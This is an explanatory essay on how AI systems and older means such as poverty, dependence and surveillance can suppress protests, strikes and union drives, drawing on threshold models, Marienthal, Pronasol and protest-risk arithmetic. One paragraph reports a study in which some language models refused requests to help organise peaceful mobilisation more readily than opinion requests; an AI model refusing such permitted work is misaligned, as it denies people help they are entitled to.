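# How AI systems could suppress collective mobilisation

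## What collective mobilisation needs and how it can be prevented

Collective mobilisation means people acting together in public for a shared demand, as in a protest, strike, boycott or union drive. It is one of the few ways people without office or wealth can put pressure on a government or an employer. It is hard to start because people who share a grievance also need spare time, courage, a way to reach one another and a reason to believe that others will turn up. Governments and employers who feared such action have long tried to undermine these conditions with informers, censors and blacklists, and sometimes by keeping people poor and dependent. Software that recognises faces, predicts behaviour, selects what each person sees and writes text at almost no cost now affects the same conditions, sometimes by design and sometimes perhaps without anyone intending it.

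Demobilisation is a fall in people's willingness or ability to act together, whatever the cause. Suppression is demobilisation that someone brings about on purpose. If the residents of a town stop going to union meetings because they spend their evenings on a video app, they have demobilised, even if nobody at the company that runs the app ever thought about unions. Showing suppression therefore requires evidence of a purpose as well as of a fall in activity. Suppression also differs a little from political repression, which *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* describes as ranging from the surveillance of ordinary citizens to the torture of activists, and as targeting people's views as well as their conduct. Suppression concerns only joint action, and employers as well as states can practise it. Mobilisation here includes both social movements and temporary gatherings,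 which *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) distinguishes.

Four kinds of system count as AI-mediated here. Recognition systems match a face or voice to an identity. Prediction systems use past data to estimate what a person or crowd is likely to do. Ranking systems set the order in which users see posts, videos or search results. Text-generating systems, such as chatbots, write what a user asks for or decline to. A government can cut off a city's internet without any of these, so *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists shutdowns and platform bans among the non-AI means of control. The same paper argues that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices rather than originate them, and that they sharply cut the cost and labour of surveillance. If that is right, the question to ask about any given system is how much cheaper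 or more exact it makes something that officials and managers already did by hand.

### Why a shared grievance is not enough

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest may not act on it, even if all of them are rational and would gain from success. Many economists and political scientists had taken it for granted that they would. Suppose that 5,000 workers would all get a higher wage from a successful strike. Each of them gets the rise whether or not she strikes, and her own choice will almost never decide the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that, in general, if the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's contribution will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can enjoy it without contributing. Each worker therefore does best by staying at work while the others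 strike. This is called the free-rider problem, and since all the workers can reason this way, it may mean that there is no strike at all.

Olson's claim holds even where everyone in a large group agrees about the goal and the method. He argued that large groups overcome this problem only through coercion or a separate incentive that goes only to those who contribute, and he concluded that in most circumstances unions cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership. Small groups are an exception. Their members may well take some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for them. If Olson is right, large groups with a grievance are normally quiet, so a quiet population is weak evidence that anybody has suppressed it.

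People do march, however, and often without pay or compulsion. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, recalls that in the late 1980s most scholars of collective action thought about free riding and paid little attention to how people communicate. He treats mobilisation as a coordination problem as well. In his example, each person in a population of millions wants to march provided that a million others do. Everybody staying at home is then a stable outcome, since nobody has reason to march alone, but so is everybody marching.

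A free rider has less reason to join a protest when many others are going, while someone facing a coordination problem has more. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) models both cases, calling the first a discouragement environment and the second an encouragement environment, and examines what happens when people's information becomes more alike. In a version where the number of protesters needed for success is fixed, greater similarity can never lower the chance of success in an encouragement environment, but it can in a discouragement environment. So in an encouragement environment, media that show every citizen something different could only hurt a protest or make no difference, while in a discouragement environment they might conceivably help it.

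### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts from the observation that people differ in how many others they want acting with them before they act, a difference that averages hide. A person's participation threshold is the number, or share, of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. In a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person waits for a larger crowd. Strikes work similarly, and Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

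Granovetter's example has 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will act alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, because everyone else needs at least two people to act first. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

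The general statement is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let C(x) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then

r(t + 1) = C[r(t)],

and joining stops at the first share r it reaches for which C(r) = r. In the altered crowd that happens at 1 per cent.

An authority could therefore prevent the riot by deterring or removing one person, if it knew which one. This is probably harder than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with simulated people who do not follow their thresholds exactly. Each person's probability of joining rises as the crowd approaches their threshold and equals one half when it gets there, and anyone who has joined may drop out again. With an average error of about 3 per cent, most of the fragility disappeared, because someone eventually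 filled the gap by chance. Even groups with too few people willing to go first sometimes mobilised spontaneously, and this effect was much stronger in larger groups. Arresting the likely starters should therefore work better against a small workplace committee than against a large city crowd. These findings come from arithmetic and simulation, and Granovetter's article included no empirical test.

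### What people know about one another

A threshold refers to what others do, but people often have to guess at that, and under a harsh government they guess badly. Preference falsification is stating in public a view that differs from one's private view, because of social or official pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presents a formal model in which a person who must publicly side with the government or the opposition weighs reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows with that side's share of public support. Integrity matters because people feel discomfort when they say what they do not believe. When the opposition looks small, only those who loathe the government will side with it. As the opposition's expected size grows, milder and milder opponents of the government switch, and each switch makes the opposition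 look larger to the rest.

The model was meant to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, and in the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989. He wrote that people had misled one another and themselves by hiding their dislike of communist rule, and had lent their governments an "aura of invincibility". Surprise does not prove the theory, since a government may also fall because many people change their minds quickly. But the theory explains how a small event could set off a large collapse, and it suggests that a ruler can work to prevent one by making the opposition look smaller, without winning anyone over. *When Do Institutions Suddenly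 Collapse?* turned Kuran's argument into a computer simulation and, after some refinements, reproduced the pattern of rare but sweeping cascades. The likelihood of a cascade depended partly on how much of the whole society citizens could see.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of protest in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. According to her account, as summarised in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a small protest that is larger than expected can reveal strong hidden opposition and grow explosively, while a big protest that is slightly smaller than expected can lead to a rapid collapse. By raising expectations, a false rumour of an enormous turnout might therefore damage a movement as much as a false report of a tiny one.

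It is still not enough for each person to learn that a protest will happen. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) describes two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. One sees the other look up at the shout, but cannot tell whether the other has seen her. So she stays on the bus, although she knows that both of them heard the invitation. They lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) applies this idea in simulations where a person is ready to take part only as a member of a large enough group in which it is common knowledge that all would act if all did. In that model, everybody in the group must have a direct link to everybody else.

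In practice, nobody thinks through endless layers of who knows what. Chwe argues that people don't need to, because a public event such as a rally, a ceremony or a loudspeaker announcement lets them see that others are hearing the same thing. He reports one field test, which the political scientist Eric Arias ran with UNESCO's office in Mexico in a rural community in Oaxaca. People who heard a radio drama against violence towards women on a CD player at home showed no significant change in attitude, but the same programme did have an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. The test supports the mechanism, but it measured attitudes in one community and did not concern protest, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in politics.

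If coordination is what threatens a ruler, we would expect censors to restrict public communication most heavily, and Chwe says that they typically do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models and found a similar pattern in those developed in China. These models refused requests to help mobilise people more readily than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. The experiments cannot show whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices produced the pattern.

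### A rule for joining

The ideas above fit into one inequality. It is a simplification made for this text, and none of these works states it in this form. A person joins when

G + S(k) > T + q(k)F.

G is the satisfaction a person gets from joining, whether by acting on their convictions or by standing up for people they care about. k is the number of others the person expects to take part, and S(k) is the solidarity gained from their company. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) lists the desire to affiliate with a cause among the reasons people join. On the right side, T is the time and money that joining takes, q(k) is the chance of punishment in a crowd of that size, and F is the harm the punishment would do. A person's threshold is the smallest k at which the left side exceeds the right. The rule leaves out the benefit of winning the demand because, as Olson argued, one person's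 presence hardly alters the result. Kuran's 1989 model omits it for the same reason.

This example of how the terms interact uses invented numbers and ignores solidarity. G is 4, T is 2 and F is 50. The police can catch and punish ten people in any crowd, so the chance of being among them is about 10/k. The person joins if 4 is more than 2 + 500/k, so she needs just over 250 others. If the police can catch twenty people, she needs just over 500. She also needs just over 500 if the police can still catch only ten but T, the burden on her time, rises from 2 to 3. In this example, a modest extra burden on her time has the same effect as doubling the number of people the police can catch.

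The result changes if punishment no longer depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose cameras record everyone, the authorities identify people afterwards, and each participant faces a 5 per cent chance of punishment however many come. The right side is now 2 + 2.5, which is more than 4 at every k, so she stays at home even if she expects a million others to come. Mobilisation has relied on safety in numbers, and monitoring that scales with the crowd would remove that protection. Whether real systems come close to this is an empirical question.

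The means of demobilisation enter the rule at different places:

| Means | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Poverty, shortage and long working hours | T rises, because a lost day's pay hurts more; G may fall if people stop expecting anything from politics |
| Personalised distraction (content chosen or generated for one person that takes up time and attention) | T rises, because there is something more attractive to give up; G falls as the grievance gets less thought |
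| Monitoring and recognition | q rises, and may stop falling as k grows |
| Conditional provision (giving or withholding jobs, food, credit or services according to political conduct) | F rises |
| Fake accounts, discouraging messages and flooding (publishing so much else that a call to act is hard to notice) | Expected k falls |
| Censorship, and AI systems that refuse to help with organising | Expected k falls, since no common knowledge forms; T rises for organisers |

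A fall in expected k both reduces solidarity and raises the chance of punishment. It is also the only change an authority can make without altering anyone's circumstances. In the example with ten arrests, a person who would have joined 300 others stays away if false reports convince her that only 200 are coming.

The terms are not fully independent, because one change can affect more than one of them. Harsher punishment raises F, but it may also make people angrier and so raise G. Hardship can likewise give people a grievance while reducing their means to act on it. *'Nothing to lose or a world to win'* reviews studies in which repression deterred protest, mobilised people or pushed them towards different tactics, and stresses that people in similar conditions perceive repression differently. The risk in the rule is therefore the risk as a person sees it, so a camera that does not work may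 deter as well as one that does. Formal models of self-censorship treat speech in much the same way, as a decision that weighs conviction against expected penalty.

AI systems could also make mobilisation easier. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) discusses networks in which many real people post AI-written variants of a shared message. It suggests that dissidents could use such tools to phrase opposition in ways that avoid takedowns and arrest, and to release thousands of messages at once so that no one dissents alone. In the rule, this would lower q and raise the expected k. The paper argues that this could happen but does not report observing it. It adds that whoever controls the hub of such a network gains disproportionate control over what the network spreads.

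The rule covers only whether people gather. Even a large crowd can achieve nothing if it has lost its leverage, which is its ability to harm rulers or employers by withholding its work, taxes or obedience.

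## How poverty, scarcity and dependence have kept people out of politics

Poverty kept people out of politics long before anybody could automate surveillance. Poor people may lack the time, money and energy to take part, and those who lose their jobs may withdraw from public life altogether. Others depend on an employer or official who could take away their wages, housing or food.

Whether hardship counts as suppression depends on where it came from. Hardship is engineered if someone made people poorer or less secure to keep them quiet, exploited if someone took advantage of hardship that arose for other reasons, and incidental if it kept people quiet without anyone seeking that result. Most of the good data is on voting, because governments count votes and pollsters ask about them. Voting is quick and normally secret, and people seldom lose their jobs over it, so it is an imperfect guide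 to protests and strikes.

### Time, money and energy

In many democracies the poor take part in politics less than the rich. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explains this with a resource model, in which people need time, money and civic skills to take part in politics. Civic skills are the ability to communicate and organise. People learn some of them early in life and others at work, in associations and in churches. If the model is right, someone who loses a job loses not only income but also a place to practise speaking at meetings and working with others.

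The model is hard to test because poor people differ from rich people in many other ways, above all in education. Low participation may also make people poorer, since politicians have less reason to help those who do not vote. Schaub (2021), in *Acute Financial Hardship and Voter Turnout*, addressed these problems using the timing of monthly payments in Germany. Wages and other monthly payments must arrive by the end of the month, but banks make no transfers at weekends, so when a month ends on a weekend the money arrives on the Friday before. If the next month ends on a weekday, that income has to last longer than usual, 32.1 days on average instead of 29.8. These longer gaps between payments come so irregularly that people can hardly plan for them. Using surveys of more than three million people, Schaub compared respondents whom pollsters happened to interview during the longer gaps with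 those they interviewed at other times, and then looked at turnout in some 1,100 elections since 1945.

In stretched months, the share of poor respondents who intended to vote was 1 to 5 percentage points lower, depending on the survey. Near the end of those months, it was 1.5 to 11 points lower. Only people who were already poor reacted this way. The drop appeared among people in low-paid work but not among the unemployed, whose rent the state pays. It also appeared among people living alone but not among those living with a partner. In stretched months, respondents more often felt sad, restless and short of energy, and more often thought politics was too complicated for them or beyond their influence. Their interest in politics and their social contacts did not clearly change.

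Actual turnout was 2 points lower in elections that fell in stretched months, and 5 points lower in those that fell in the last week. The second figure looks too large, because Schaub estimates that about 16 per cent of German voters are poor. If only they stayed at home, at the highest rate found in any of the surveys, total turnout would fall by less than 2 points. Perhaps many people who tell pollsters they will vote don't do so when money is short, or perhaps elections in those weeks differ in some other way. The effect on poor people's intentions is the more reliable result. Any effect on turnout was unintended, since nobody designed the banking calendar with voting in mind.

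*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports an experiment in which a non-profit organisation gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments had no effect on political participation, and the researchers could rule out an effect as big as the usual gap in turnout between people on different incomes. This fits with the German findings if participation depends on the strain of running out of money and not on the level of income, but that is a guess. Money may also affect participation over a much longer period. Holbein's *This is the link between voting in elections and income* describes research in which extra income for poorer families made their children more likely to vote as adults, and Ojeda (2018) found two separate gaps in participation between rich and poor, whose sizes change over the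 course of life. An authority could not rely on small changes in people's income to keep them out of politics within a few years.

Mullainathan and Shafir (2013), an economist and a psychologist, made a more ambitious claim in *Scarcity*. They argued that a pressing shortage, such as a shortage of money, takes up attention and leaves less for everything else. They published two supporting studies with Anandi Mani and Jiaying Zhao the same year. In one, visitors to a New Jersey shopping mall thought about how they would pay for a car repair and then took reasoning tests. Poorer visitors did worse if the repair cost $1,500 than if it cost $150, while the cost made no difference for richer visitors. In the other, sugar-cane farmers in southern India did better on similar tests after the harvest, when they had money, than before it.

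Later work has weakened the claim. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed just before or just after payday. The two groups scored about the same on cognitive tests, although those still waiting for their pay were more impatient about money. In 2018 a large replication project failed to reproduce a finding by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir that people given few turns in a game became mentally tired. When Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated their own experiments, they did not find the tiredness either, though people with few turns still tended to borrow too many from later rounds. Schaub cites both the payday study and the original work by Shah and colleagues as evidence that poverty affects the mind almost at once, which is more than they now support. None of these studies measured political activity.

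Time fits the resource model least well. Steven Rosenstone (1982) found that in the 1974 American elections, people who had just lost their jobs voted less than similar people in work, while the long-term unemployed voted at nearly the normal rate. According to *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (Aytaç, Rau and Stokes, 2018), he thought the newly unemployed were too busy applying for benefits and adjusting to their situation. But losing a full-time job frees about forty hours a week, and American time-use surveys show that the jobless spend more time than others watching television, looking after relatives and sleeping. Aytaç and colleagues examined twenty US elections between 1974 and 2014, using official surveys that averaged about 112,000 interviews each. In eighteen of those elections, unemployed people voted significantly less than comparable people with jobs. The gap was about 7 points both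 in 1982, when unemployment was highest in that period, and in 2000, when it was lowest.

People with jobs may have less time for politics than people without them. *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout* found that when employment rises, people follow the media less and know less about politics, and turnout falls in elections for state governor, though not for president. Long working hours can therefore keep people out of politics. Unemployment can too, but that effect needs a different explanation.

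### Withdrawal from public life in Marienthal

The best-known study of people with free time and little wish to use it comes from Marienthal, a factory village of about 1,500 people near Vienna. Its textile works shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, wrote that all but eighty people were jobless, whereas the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, part of an online archive, puts unemployment at about half the workers and three quarters of the families. A research team from Vienna worked there from late 1931 until May 1932. The researchers handed out clothes, ran a dressmaking course and offered free medical consultations. Without presenting themselves as observers, they also collected life histories, time sheets, meal records and the books of local clubs.

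Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal*, the book that the team published in 1933, reported these changes:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929 to 1931 | down 49% |
| Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, a serious socialist daily | 1927 to 1930 | down 60% |
| Subscriptions to the *Kleine Blatt*, a lighter paper with the same politics | 1927 to 1930 | down 27% |
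| Social Democratic Party membership | 1927 to 1931 | down 33% |
| German nationalist athletic club membership | 1927 to 1931 | down 52% |
| Social Democratic cremation society membership | 1927 to 1931 | up 19% |

Cost cannot explain most of this. The library had abolished its borrowing charge and recently added to its stock. The *Arbeiterzeitung* charged the unemployed four groschen a copy and lost more than half its subscribers, while the *Kleine Blatt* charged ten and kept most of its own. The political clubs had cut their fees for jobless members to almost nothing. The organisations that held steady or grew were those that saved their members money. The cycling club made it easier to pay for compulsory insurance, and the cremation society spared families the cost of a funeral in return for a small contribution. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that people still held the same convictions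 but, under the pressure of daily life, were no longer moved to act on them.

Lazarsfeld called this attitude resignation. People made their situation bearable by wanting less, and he thought even the children did this. Marienthal's schoolchildren wished for Christmas presents worth 1.5 schillings on average, compared with 4 for children from neighbouring villages with less unemployment. He also sorted the inhabitants by attitude. The 14 per cent he called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings, the 47 per cent he called resigned had 30, and the 39 per cent he called broken had 23. Poorer people were in lower spirits, but lower income may not have been the cause, since energetic people may also have been better at finding odd jobs. Lazarsfeld expected a collapse as unemployment relief ran out.

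The study has several weaknesses as evidence about politics. The team had no comparison village for its figures on clubs and newspapers. Its counts start in 1927, before the closure but just after the firm had laid off half its workers in the second half of 1926, so they do not isolate the effect of the final shutdown. Some of the clubs' missing members had moved away; the team reports this of the glee club, which had recruited mainly from the office staff. Turnout stayed above 90 per cent, but voting was compulsory in Austria, so the figure is weak evidence of political interest. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, adds that later admirers have largely overlooked the study's political origins in Austrian socialism.

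The people of Marienthal did not all turn against one another. Anonymous denunciations for working while claiming relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and most of the later ones were unfounded. But neighbours also fed one another's children, and local officials thought that public spirit had neither risen nor fallen overall. The party branches quarrelled less than before. Jahoda and colleagues remarked on the curious contrast with Germany, where mass unemployment accompanied violent political conflict. They suggested that everyone in Marienthal shared the same fate, or that the Austrian temperament played some part. Neither explanation is very convincing, and the contrast is a good reason not to treat Marienthal as the normal result of unemployment.

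Nothing in the study indicates that the owners closed the works to quieten the village. The firm lowered the rents, waived them for December 1931, and handed out food vouchers and firewood. The hardship and the villagers' withdrawal from politics were side effects of the closure, and the withdrawal benefited nobody in particular.

### Dependence on an employer

Marienthal was also a company town, where one firm provided the jobs and owned every house and the tavern. This dependence was evidently not enough to stop the workers from organising while the factory was open. Soldiers put down their first strike for higher wages in 1890, but by about 1900 the village was politically active, and in 1925 the entire workforce joined a national textile strike.

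Other employers used such dependence on purpose. In many American coal towns, the lease on a miner's house ended with his job. At Matewan, West Virginia, in May 1920, private detectives working for a coal company evicted the families of miners who had joined the union. Because the evictions targeted union members, this hardship was engineered. But the evictions ended in a gunfight, and the following year thousands of miners in the region took up arms. In Pullman, a company town near Chicago, the railway-carriage manufacturer that owned the housing cut wages by about a quarter during the depression that began in 1893 but did not lower rents. Its workers went on strike in May 1894. The wage cut was probably a response to falling orders, so this hardship was incidental, although the company later refused to rehire union members. In both towns people acted despite having a great deal to lose,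 apparently because the firm had harmed all of them at once and they could see who had done it.

A blacklist stops individual workers from finding jobs with other employers after a dismissal, and they may never learn why. In 2009 the British data protection regulator seized the files of the Consulting Association, a private body that kept records on 3,213 construction workers, including notes on their union activity and their complaints about safety. More than forty companies had used the records to check job applicants. The files are rare documentary proof that hardship was imposed deliberately, but they do not show how many other workers stayed silent for fear of being added to the list.

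In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki extended the point from single firms to whole economies. According to him, most economists by then agreed that governments could abolish mass unemployment by borrowing and spending. This would also raise businesses' sales and profits, yet business leaders had opposed it in the United States, in France and in Germany before Hitler. Kalecki gave three reasons. First, if employment depends on private investment, governments have to avoid anything that might shake business confidence, and public spending would free them from this constraint. Second, business leaders disliked what the money would buy, such as public investment that might lead to nationalisation, or subsidies for ordinary people's consumption. Third, under permanent full employment "the sack" would lose its force as a disciplinary measure, and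 workers would grow more confident and strike more often. He believed that business leaders valued discipline in the factories more than profits.

Kalecki inferred this motive from a pattern of behaviour. He cited no letter or minute in which an employer asked for unemployment to weaken workers, and he accepted that his opponents might sincerely believe their economic arguments. His American example, the sharp cut in the budget deficit that ended the recovery in 1937, could also be explained by politicians' belief in balanced budgets. His stronger evidence is that big business did not oppose full employment in Nazi Germany, where the state had abolished the trade unions and built concentration camps. If Kalecki was right, employers wanted a disciplined workforce and did not much mind whether unemployment or political terror produced it.

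Unemployment can discipline workers even if nobody created it for that purpose. In a model by Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), each firm pays slightly more than it has to, so that its workers will be afraid of losing their jobs. When every firm does this, labour becomes expensive and firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes workers everywhere afraid of dismissal. Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) found that American unions went on strike less often when unemployment was high, as one would expect if the threat of dismissal works. This supports Kalecki's mechanism but does not establish motive. On the evidence so far, employers have exploited unemployment, and it is a plausible inference that they engineered it on a national scale.

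### Dependence on a ruling party

Governments can also give or withhold money and food according to how people behave politically. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000 while holding regular elections. In *Voting for Autocracy*, Magaloni (2006) studied how the PRI distributed money from Pronasol, an anti-poverty programme that began in 1989. After allowing for differences in poverty, she found that the government used the programme to keep the support of places that might defect to the opposition and to punish those that had already elected it.

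This arrangement gave each town a reason to stay loyal even if most of its people disliked the PRI. A single town that voted for the opposition would lose its funds at once, while the PRI stayed in power nationally. Towns would be better off only if many of them defected together, so each did best to wait for the others. A person deciding whether to join a protest faces the same problem. The PRI exploited poverty that already existed. The evidence that it cut funds to opposition towns comes from spending figures, which leave some room for doubt because opposition mayors may also have been worse at obtaining federal money.

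When opponents of Venezuela's President Hugo Chávez signed petitions for a vote on removing him, the authorities gave government offices a database of the signers' names, known as Maisanta. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and colleagues, 2011) matched the names to household surveys. After the list was released in 2004, the signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent, and the share of them in work fell by 1.3 percentage points. The timing suggests that some officials used the list to identify opponents and punish them. An average loss of 5 per cent would not ruin many people, but everyone else could see that signing a petition put their income at risk.

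From 2016 the government of Nicolás Maduro sold cheap boxes of food through local committees with ties to the ruling party, when shops were short of basic goods. In 2017 it introduced the "homeland card", an identity card for claiming benefits. At the May 2018 presidential election, party workers scanned these cards at stalls near polling stations, and Maduro had spoken publicly of a prize for card-holders who voted. The scan could record that a person had voted but not for whom. That difference may not have mattered much to a family that needed the next food box and was not sure what the party could find out. The shortages came largely from price controls, economic mismanagement and a fall in oil income, so the government exploited hardship that it had caused, but not for this purpose. Making food and benefits conditional in this way also mobilises people, because it brings them out to vote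 for the government.

### When hardship brings people out

Hardship has also preceded some of the largest revolts on record. Davies (1962), in *Toward a Theory of Revolution*, tried to explain why revolutions so often follow periods of progress. People who have been poor for generations expect little, he argued, and tend towards resignation. When conditions improve for many years, their expectations rise. If a sharp reversal follows, the gap between what they expect and what they get becomes intolerable. His three main cases were the Dorr Rebellion of 1842 in Rhode Island, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. However, Davies started from cases where a revolution had occurred. A fair test would also have to count the many countries that suffered a slump after long growth without any revolution.

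Research on food prices comes closer to such a test, because world prices affect many countries at once. Bellemare (2015), in *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, compared monthly world food prices between 1990 and 2011 with the number of news reports about food-related unrest. Unrest can itself disrupt harvests and trade, so he used natural disasters to isolate price changes unrelated to politics. Higher prices led to more unrest, but price volatility did not. Hendrix and Haggard (2015) studied major cities in Africa and Asia between 1961 and 2010 and found that high world food prices brought more protests and riots in democracies than in autocracies. Autocratic governments may have kept food cheap in the cities, or people there may have been more afraid to protest.

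Sri Lanka in 2022 shows how quickly a population can mobilise. The country had run out of foreign currency to pay for imports. Drivers queued for days for fuel, power cuts lasted up to 13 hours a day, and food prices soared. Protesters gathered at President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's private home on 31 March, set up a camp on the Colombo seafront in April and stormed his official residence on 9 July. He fled abroad within days and resigned. The loss of tourism during the pandemic had contributed to the crisis, but people could also blame decisions by Rajapaksa's government, such as large tax cuts in 2019 and a sudden ban on chemical fertiliser in 2021. The hardship was incidental, in that the government had not sought it and gained nothing from it.

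In the United States, losing a job seems to make people less likely to vote in states with low unemployment and more likely to vote in states with high unemployment. Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (2012) describes a comparison that found this pattern between Americans who lost their jobs shortly before Election Day and others who lost theirs shortly after it. The pattern did not hold for people who had left their jobs voluntarily, so free time cannot explain it.

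Aytaç and colleagues found a weaker effect, in which unemployed people regained some of their usual turnout but did not exceed it. In 1982, people who had been out of work for about three months were 3.8 points more likely to vote than those who had just lost their jobs. In 2000, when unemployment was low, the difference was only 1.1 points and may have been due to chance. With three exceptions, turnout recovered this way in every election held when unemployment was above 5.7 per cent and in none held when it was lower.

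One possible reason is that people blame themselves less when they see many others in the same position. Another is that politicians start to talk about unemployment and say whose fault it is. Aytaç and colleagues tested both explanations in an experiment with 750 unemployed Americans shortly before the 2016 presidential election. One group read nothing, another read a short news story about a woman struggling to find work, and a third read the same story followed by a passage that blamed politicians for unemployment. The story alone made people feel less guilty about being out of work, but no more inclined to vote. Adding the passage about politicians made people angrier and raised their stated likelihood of voting by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by about half a point among those who had not voted in 2012. An earlier trial with 810 employed people found no such effect.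 People stated their intentions just after reading, so the effect may have faded before polling day.

High unemployment may push some people who still have jobs to vote, presumably because they are worried or angry. In research on nine presidential elections between 1976 and 2008, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, higher unemployment went with higher turnout, even though the unemployed themselves voted less than people in work. Across 29 countries, *The Welfare State, Turnout, and the Economy* (1992) found that bad economic times raised turnout where the welfare state was either very small or very large, and lowered it in between. The rise where the welfare state was very large suggests that depending on the state does not simply make people passive.

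### What separates the two outcomes

One possible explanation, which fits some cases better than others, is that hardship demobilises people when it is chronic, private and tied to dependence, and mobilises them when it is sudden, shared and easy to blame on rulers. Sri Lanka and Mexico under the PRI fit this well. Other cases fit only in part, and the North Korean famine of the 1990s hardly fits at all, because it killed at least hundreds of thousands of people within a few years and brought no uprising.

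| Case | Sudden? | Shared? | Whom people could blame | What happened | Origin of the hardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wage-earners in stretched months | Yes | Not visibly | Nobody obvious | Fewer of the poor meant to vote | Incidental |
| Marienthal after 1929 | At first | Yes | The government, in some people's view | Political clubs and papers lost support | Incidental |
| Pullman, 1894 | Yes | Yes | The employer | Strike | Incidental |
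| Mexico under Pronasol | No | Within each town | The PRI, which also paid out the money | Many poor towns stayed loyal | Exploited |
| Sri Lanka, 2022 | Yes | Yes | The president | Mass protest, and he fell | Incidental |
| North Korea, 1990s | Yes | Widely | The government, but at great risk | No uprising | Mostly incidental |

A sudden shock does not by itself mobilise people. The shocks that Schaub studied were sudden, and they made people less willing to vote. Shared misfortune was not enough in Marienthal either, where nearly every family was in the same position. In the American experiment, reading about another jobless person's troubles did not make people keener to vote, but hearing that politicians were responsible did.

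But people who blame the government do not always act on it. Jahoda and colleagues describe a father in Marienthal who held the government responsible for the misery and concluded that it was only fair for the government to support him. He belonged to the Socialist Party but took little interest in politics, and liked to go for walks and play cards. He seems to have lacked any belief that acting would help, since he did not think that things would ever get better in the village. Aytaç and colleagues cite psychologists who say that anger grows stronger when people think they can do something about an injustice. For a few days at the end of a long month, many of the poor Germans in Schaub's surveys lost the belief that they could influence politics.

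Dependence does not always keep people out of politics. The evicted miners of West Virginia and the tenants of Pullman depended on their employers for almost everything, yet they fought back when the employer hurt them all together. Dependence seems to restrain people most when an authority can reward or punish them separately, as Mexico's PRI did with towns and the Venezuelan government did with individual petition signers. Someone who stays out of a rebellion can then hope to be spared. The authority needs to know who has done what, which for most of history has required informers, clerks and lists.

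## How being watched makes people hold back

A camera network linked to a database of identity photographs can produce such a list with few informers or clerks. It may also make much of the punishment unnecessary, because people may stay at home if they expect the authorities to identify and punish them. This is deterrence, whereas in pre-emption the police find and stop organisers or participants before an action grows.

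Surveillance can deter only people who know about it or suspect it, which is presumably why China's internet regulator told users in 2015 that "the cyber police are right by your side". A person who thinks she may be watched guesses how likely the system is to identify her, how likely a penalty is to follow, and how much the penalty would hurt. If she puts the chance of identification at 40 per cent, the chance that a fine follows at 50 per cent and the fine at €500, her expected loss is €100. She may then stay at home, go with her face covered and her phone switched off, or do something less visible, such as giving the organisers money.

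### Safety in numbers

People are safer in a large crowd because the police can arrest only a limited number of them. If the police can make 100 arrests in a day, they can catch 10 per cent of a march of 1,000 people but only 1 per cent of a march of 10,000. The limit depends on the number of officers, vans and cells, which does not increase with the size of the march.

Automated identification could remove the limit, because no officer has to catch anybody if software compares the recorded faces with an official register and an office posts the fines. Take again the invented case in which each marcher faces a 5 per cent risk, however many come:

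| Marchers | Risk if police can make 100 arrests | Risk if 5 per cent receive fines |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The smallest march would be safer under this system than under the old one, but the largest would lose almost all of its protection. Large marches do the most to show other people how widespread opposition is.

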